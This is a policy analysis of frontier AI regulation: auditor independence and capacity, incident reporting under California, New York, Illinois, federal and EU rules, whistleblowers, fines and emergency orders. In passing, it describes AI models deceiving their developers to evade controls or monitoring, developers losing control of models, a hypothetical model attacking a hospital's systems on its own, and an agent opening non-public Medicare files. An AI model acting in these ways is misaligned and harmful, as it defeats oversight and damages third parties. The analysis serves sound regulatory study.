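A frontier AI audit needs people who understand model testing, computer security and corporate governance, and sometimes specialists in fields such as virology. Few organisations have all of this expertise. Many of the best-qualified people work for AI developers or own shares in them. A law that excludes everyone with such ties may leave too few auditors, but the audits lose credibility if it admits them freely.

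Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor may not own shares in the company, but other team members may if they disclose them. A recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. They also suggest training academics to work as part-time auditors and letting specialist firms work as subcontractors. The FRONTIER Act allows subcontracting, but the IVO remains responsible for the whole assessment.

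The late start of the Illinois duty also helps. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that it leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The history of product testing suggests that firms will respond to steady demand. Independent laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories grew partly because regulators and retailers insisted on testing, and new ones still open to deal with new hazards. But that industry took many decades to develop, and unqualified firms may step in to meet the initial demand for AI audits.

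The federal bill deals with shortages by delaying the IVO duty until a licensed organisation has room for a client. But the delay ends for every very large developer as soon as one IVO can accept one engagement. If five companies then needed an IVO and the only one could handle two, the other three would break the law through no fault of their own. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. Letting the regulator postpone a company's deadline when no IVO has room would be fairer than suspending the duty for everyone.

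### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year, even if fees that depend on the result are banned. Financial auditing has struggled with this for decades. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

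Financial regulators often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that a specialist firm would find such a limit hard to meet. With clients of equal size, the firm needs at least seven to keep each below 15%:

1 ÷ 7 ≈ 14.3%

If only eight developers needed audits, one firm would have to serve seven of them to meet the limit, which would leave almost no competition. A firm with $20 million of other business could meet it more easily, because a $1 million audit would provide under 5% of its fees. But the other business must not include consulting for the same developer, or the firm would have even more to lose from an unfavourable report.

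The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show a more extreme form of the problem. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts, using employees who were supposed to represent the regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Outside AI auditors would be freer from such pressure than Boeing's employees, but a developer that can replace its auditor every year could still exert some of it.

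After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation. The FRONTIER Act would give part of this job to the Under Secretary, but only for IVOs. In Illinois, nobody would have the job, and the main check on individual auditors is that they must sign their work. Signatures seem to help. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved financial audits.

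A more thorough remedy is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. A regulator could assign each developer an auditor from an approved list and pay the auditor from a levy on all large developers. The auditor would then have no reason to please a particular company, though it might want to please the regulator. A smaller step would be to appoint auditors for a fixed term, such as three years, and allow dismissal only with the regulator's consent.

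### Protecting secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about what auditors might leak. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

Other industries manage comparable risks. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may examine confidential records while staying out of decisions in which it could misuse them. AI auditors could limit such risks by using computers that the developer monitors and dividing the work so that few people see everything.

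These precautions can make an audit worse if the developer sets them alone. If it bans notes and lets nothing leave the building, the auditor has to write a detailed report from memory, and an inspector who later questions a finding has no working papers to check. The auditor could instead keep its papers on the developer's premises, in a locked room that the developer could not open without the auditor's consent. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs, but not compliance auditors, to keep their supporting material for five years.

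A developer that refuses access should also face consequences. Under established financial auditing standards, auditors can qualify their opinion or decline to give one if a client withholds what they need. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without an adequate reason, and that disputes go to arbitration.

### Auditing without agreed standards

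The trade group Chamber of Progress complains that AI auditors lack standards to audit against. The criticism is partly fair in Illinois, where the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements. Brundage and colleagues strongly favour auditing, but they acknowledge that frontier AI has no sufficiently detailed and universally accepted criteria.

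The gap is manageable for a compliance audit. The developer's promises are written in its framework, and auditors can check whether it kept them by ordinary methods, such as sampling records and tracing decisions to the people who made them. AEF-1, an early industry standard, also covers how evaluators should deal with developers, including access, conflicts of interest and the disclosure of limits, but it does not determine how much risk is acceptable.

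The complaint is more serious for IVO reviews. Each IVO would propose its own methods, and two might judge the same developer differently. The developer could then hire the more lenient one. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, but this leaves plenty of room for judgement.

A regulator could test how consistent auditors' judgments are by having two auditors examine the same company independently, with the same access, and comparing their conclusions before either sees the other's. The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments that "reproduce or validate" findings would allow this. The lack of a detailed standard would matter less if the auditors usually agreed. If they often disagreed, the regulator would learn which questions needed a common rule first, and would have good reason not to rely on one favourable report to decide whether a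 developer's precautions were adequate.

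## Incident reports, whistleblowers and penalties

A regulator can learn about a dangerous model without anyone testing it. The developer may have to report an incident, or an employee may reveal what the company left out of its report. But the regulator hears about an event only if someone recognises that it matters and is willing to disclose it.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

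- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to produce it does not count.

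Illinois uses the same four items, and KPMG describes New York's definition in similar terms.

The injury conditions exclude some of the events a regulator most needs to know about. If criminals copy a model's weights, the developer need not report it under the first item until someone is hurt, and by then the criminals may have had the model for months. The second item does not clearly help, because a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Suppose a user tells a model to attack a hospital's computers, and the model carries out the attack on its own, injuring 12 patients. The developer could argue that the harm is too small for the second item and that the model never escaped the user's control. Only the item on deception clearly allows a report before anyone is harmed.

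The federal FRONTIER Act, in the bill text on Representative Trahan's website, removes the injury condition for both stolen weights and loss of control. This clearly improves the rule for theft, but it makes "loss of control" harder to apply because the bill does not define the term. It could include an agent that runs for a few seconds after a stop command as well as one that copies itself to outside servers. Congress could limit the term to cases where a model acts on an outside system without authorisation or the developer cannot stop the model promptly.

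Under the EU's AI Act, an event is a "serious incident" if it leads to even one death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment. The term also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

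### When the clock starts

| Rule | The clock starts when the developer | Main deadline | Imminent danger to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| New York | Determines or reasonably believes that an incident occurred | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Illinois | Learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours | 24 hours |
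| EU Code of Practice | Learns that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No separate deadline |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that New York kept its 72-hour deadline in the final amendments. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* gives the starting point for that deadline. The Illinois statute sets no separate start date for incident reports, so the reporting duty appears to begin when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

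When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a developer's logs show strong signs of an incident on 1 March, and its investigators confirm it on 20 March. The Illinois deadline would be 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigators confirmed it, which would give it until 4 April to report.

None of these reporting deadlines runs from the incident itself, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may never have to report. A law could instead run the deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have known of the incident, and require developers to keep the logs needed to detect incidents.

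The first report can be short, which weakens the main argument for a longer deadline, that early reports are often wrong. The statutes require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's reports must also state whether the incident involved internal use.

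California and Illinois allow developers to correct a report but do not require them to. The EU's Code calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A 72-hour deadline with compulsory updates would give the regulator an early warning and a reliable account later.

The 24-hour reports go to the police or another suitable authority, so a developer may have to file a second report with the state. To limit duplication, California can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own. Illinois can do the same, but only if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits.

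### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. These dates can illustrate how each rule would work, whether or not it applied to this case.

| Rule | Would its definition cover the event? | Would a report on 10 September be on time? |
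|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not, since opening files does not by itself injure anyone | Only if OpenAI learned of the event on or after 26 August |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not, for the same reason | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Arguably, as a loss of control | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No, under the five-day deadline |

The state definitions would cover the event if the agent had deceived OpenAI's own monitoring in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, but entering someone else's system is not enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, coverage would depend on whether the agent had exceeded its instructions or had entered a badly protected website while following them.

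At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the event. A shorter deadline would not have affected that period, though better monitoring might have.

The California, Illinois and federal texts also do not require a developer to tell a system's owner when its model has entered that system. The owner may need to close the security gap or warn the people whose records were exposed. A better rule would require the developer to report any unauthorised access by a frontier model to another organisation's system, whether or not it caused injury, to both the regulator and the system's owner.

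### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may know that the company ran a hacking test ten times and published only the best result. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing certain employees for disclosing such information, or from using a contract to keep them quiet. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

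This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who comes across the ten test results would not qualify, and a contractor probably would not either. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law, but a company can create a serious danger without breaking the law. If a framework requires safeguards only once 40 attacks succeed, an engineer who considers 32 successful attacks dangerous has no violation to report.

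The list of protected recipients omits journalists and California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the incident reports. Illinois includes its equivalent agency on its list.

An employee who sues in California must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Courts can award legal fees to employees who win and can stop the retaliation while the case continues.

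Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous complaints and give monthly updates to the employee who complained. They must share complaints with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone the complaint accuses.

Illinois has similar rules on retaliation and internal reporting. According to BillTrack50, its act also extends the state's general Whistleblower Act to good-faith reports of violations. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. EU whistleblower law is broader and protects contractors and former workers who report violations of the AI Act.

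The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. Its preemption clause concerns disclosures by developers, so state protections for employees would probably survive. But if the federal law displaced SB 53's duties on developers, employees would have few violations of SB 53 left to report. Congress could avoid this gap by protecting anyone who works or has worked for a developer, including contractors, and by letting them report serious dangers as well as violations.

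### False and misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban can apply to interviews and blog posts as well as official documents. Illinois has the same rule, and KPMG describes a similar one in New York.

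Both states exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its model can break into only three of 50 programs on its own. That is accurate when the model gets one attempt at each program, but with 20 attempts it breaks into 32. If the developer had the second result and left it out, it could hardly claim good faith. If it never ran the longer test, it might have believed its statement, but a court could still ask whether relying on single attempts was reasonable.

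The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower. It applies only to the transparency report, and only if the developer knowingly makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression. It would not cover a false claim in an interview or a careless one in the report. The bill separately penalises material misrepresentations in the reports that very large developers send the regulator after an independent review.

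### What a fine costs

The table compares the maximum fines with the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Cost to the company | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.005% of revenue | Large developers |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.005%, then 0.015% | Large developers |
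| FRONTIER Act, reporting duties | $1 million per violation per day | 0.15% after 30 days | All frontier developers |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | Developers of general-purpose models |

The company earns $1 million, California's maximum fine, about every 26 minutes. The same fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the states' $500 million revenue threshold, so it is a lighter burden on the richest developers. New York's $3 million limit is also trivial for this company, although eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* presents it as a tough feature of the law.

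The state penalties also do not apply to small developers. The California and Illinois statutes require every frontier developer to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but only large developers can face civil penalties under those laws for failing to do so. Alder, the invented start-up with a model above 10^26 FLOP, could fail to report an incident without penalty under either act. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes New York's enforcement as directed at large developers too. Small developers need lower fines, but they should still face some penalty for hiding an incident.

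Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, so the maximum fine for filing a 72-hour report 37 days late would be $37 million. The US attorney general could sue, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports, although a federal case would take priority. Failing to register would cost a large developer $10,000 a day.

### Deterrence when detection is uncertain

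A fine deters a company that considers only money if the expected fine is greater than what the company gains by breaking the law:

chance of detection × fine > gain

Suppose a developer that hides an incident has a 10% chance of being caught. A $1 million fine then deters the developer only if hiding the incident is worth less than $100,000. A $600 million fine raises that limit to $60 million. Better audits and whistleblower rules can also help by raising the chance of detection. But if hiding the incident is worth $50 million, a $1 million fine is too small to deter the developer even when detection is certain.

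Companies also care about lawsuits, customers and their reputation, so small fines can have more effect than this calculation implies. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and managers may doubt they will be caught.

Daily fines can discourage a developer from reporting late. At the maximum rate, the developer in the example owes $37 million if it comes forward after 37 days. If it stays silent for a year with a 10% chance of discovery at the end, its expected fine is only $36.5 million:

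0.1 × 365 × $1 million = $36.5 million

Staying silent then costs a developer slightly less than coming forward. The regulator could remove this incentive by capping the fine for developers that come forward voluntarily and reserving much larger fines for concealment.

### Emergency orders

Fines come too late if a model is about to cause a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use in four steps:

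1. The Secretary serves a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and bears the burden of justifying the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
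4. Before it lapses, the Secretary can issue a final order with a written finding. This lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

The two orders could therefore stop a model for up to 135 days before any renewal. If the developer requested a hearing on day 10 and the decision came on day 40, the Secretary would have five days left to issue the final order.

Until the final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. After that, the federal district court in Washington could set the final order aside if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but filing a case would not pause the order. A mistaken provisional order could therefore be expensive. If it stopped all sales for 45 days, the company with $20 billion in revenue would lose about $2.5 billion. That risk is easier to justify when the danger is urgent than when it is uncertain.

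The bill does not clearly limit the power to urgent dangers. It defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can qualify even if the catastrophe itself is not near. Read literally, the definition could cover any model that currently poses a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties. The definition would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent" if it required that the harm be likely to occur before a normal rule or court case could prevent it.

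An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, normally, later models trained largely on its outputs. Violations could cost this company $10 million a day, which would add up to half a year's revenue after about 1,000 days. Wilful violators could also face up to 10 years in prison. But if the developer had already published the weights, the order would not bind people who had downloaded them independently.

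Rep. Trahan's office describes this procedure as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure might not have prevented the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, because the Commerce Department cited national security. A future administration could also avoid the hearing and time limits by giving a different reason.

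### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Requests for information are the natural first step, since the Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer before it proves any other violation. It does not have to publish these requests, so it may be doing more than is publicly visible. It appears not to have announced any fines by early December.

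California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties under SB 53 since January 2026, but no case appears to be public there either. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues concluded in November that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce their laws.

California's first annual summaries of reported incidents and employee disclosures, which will be separate and anonymised, are due from 1 January 2027. The incident summary could be empty even if serious failures had occurred, because developers do not have to report stolen weights that have not led to an injury.
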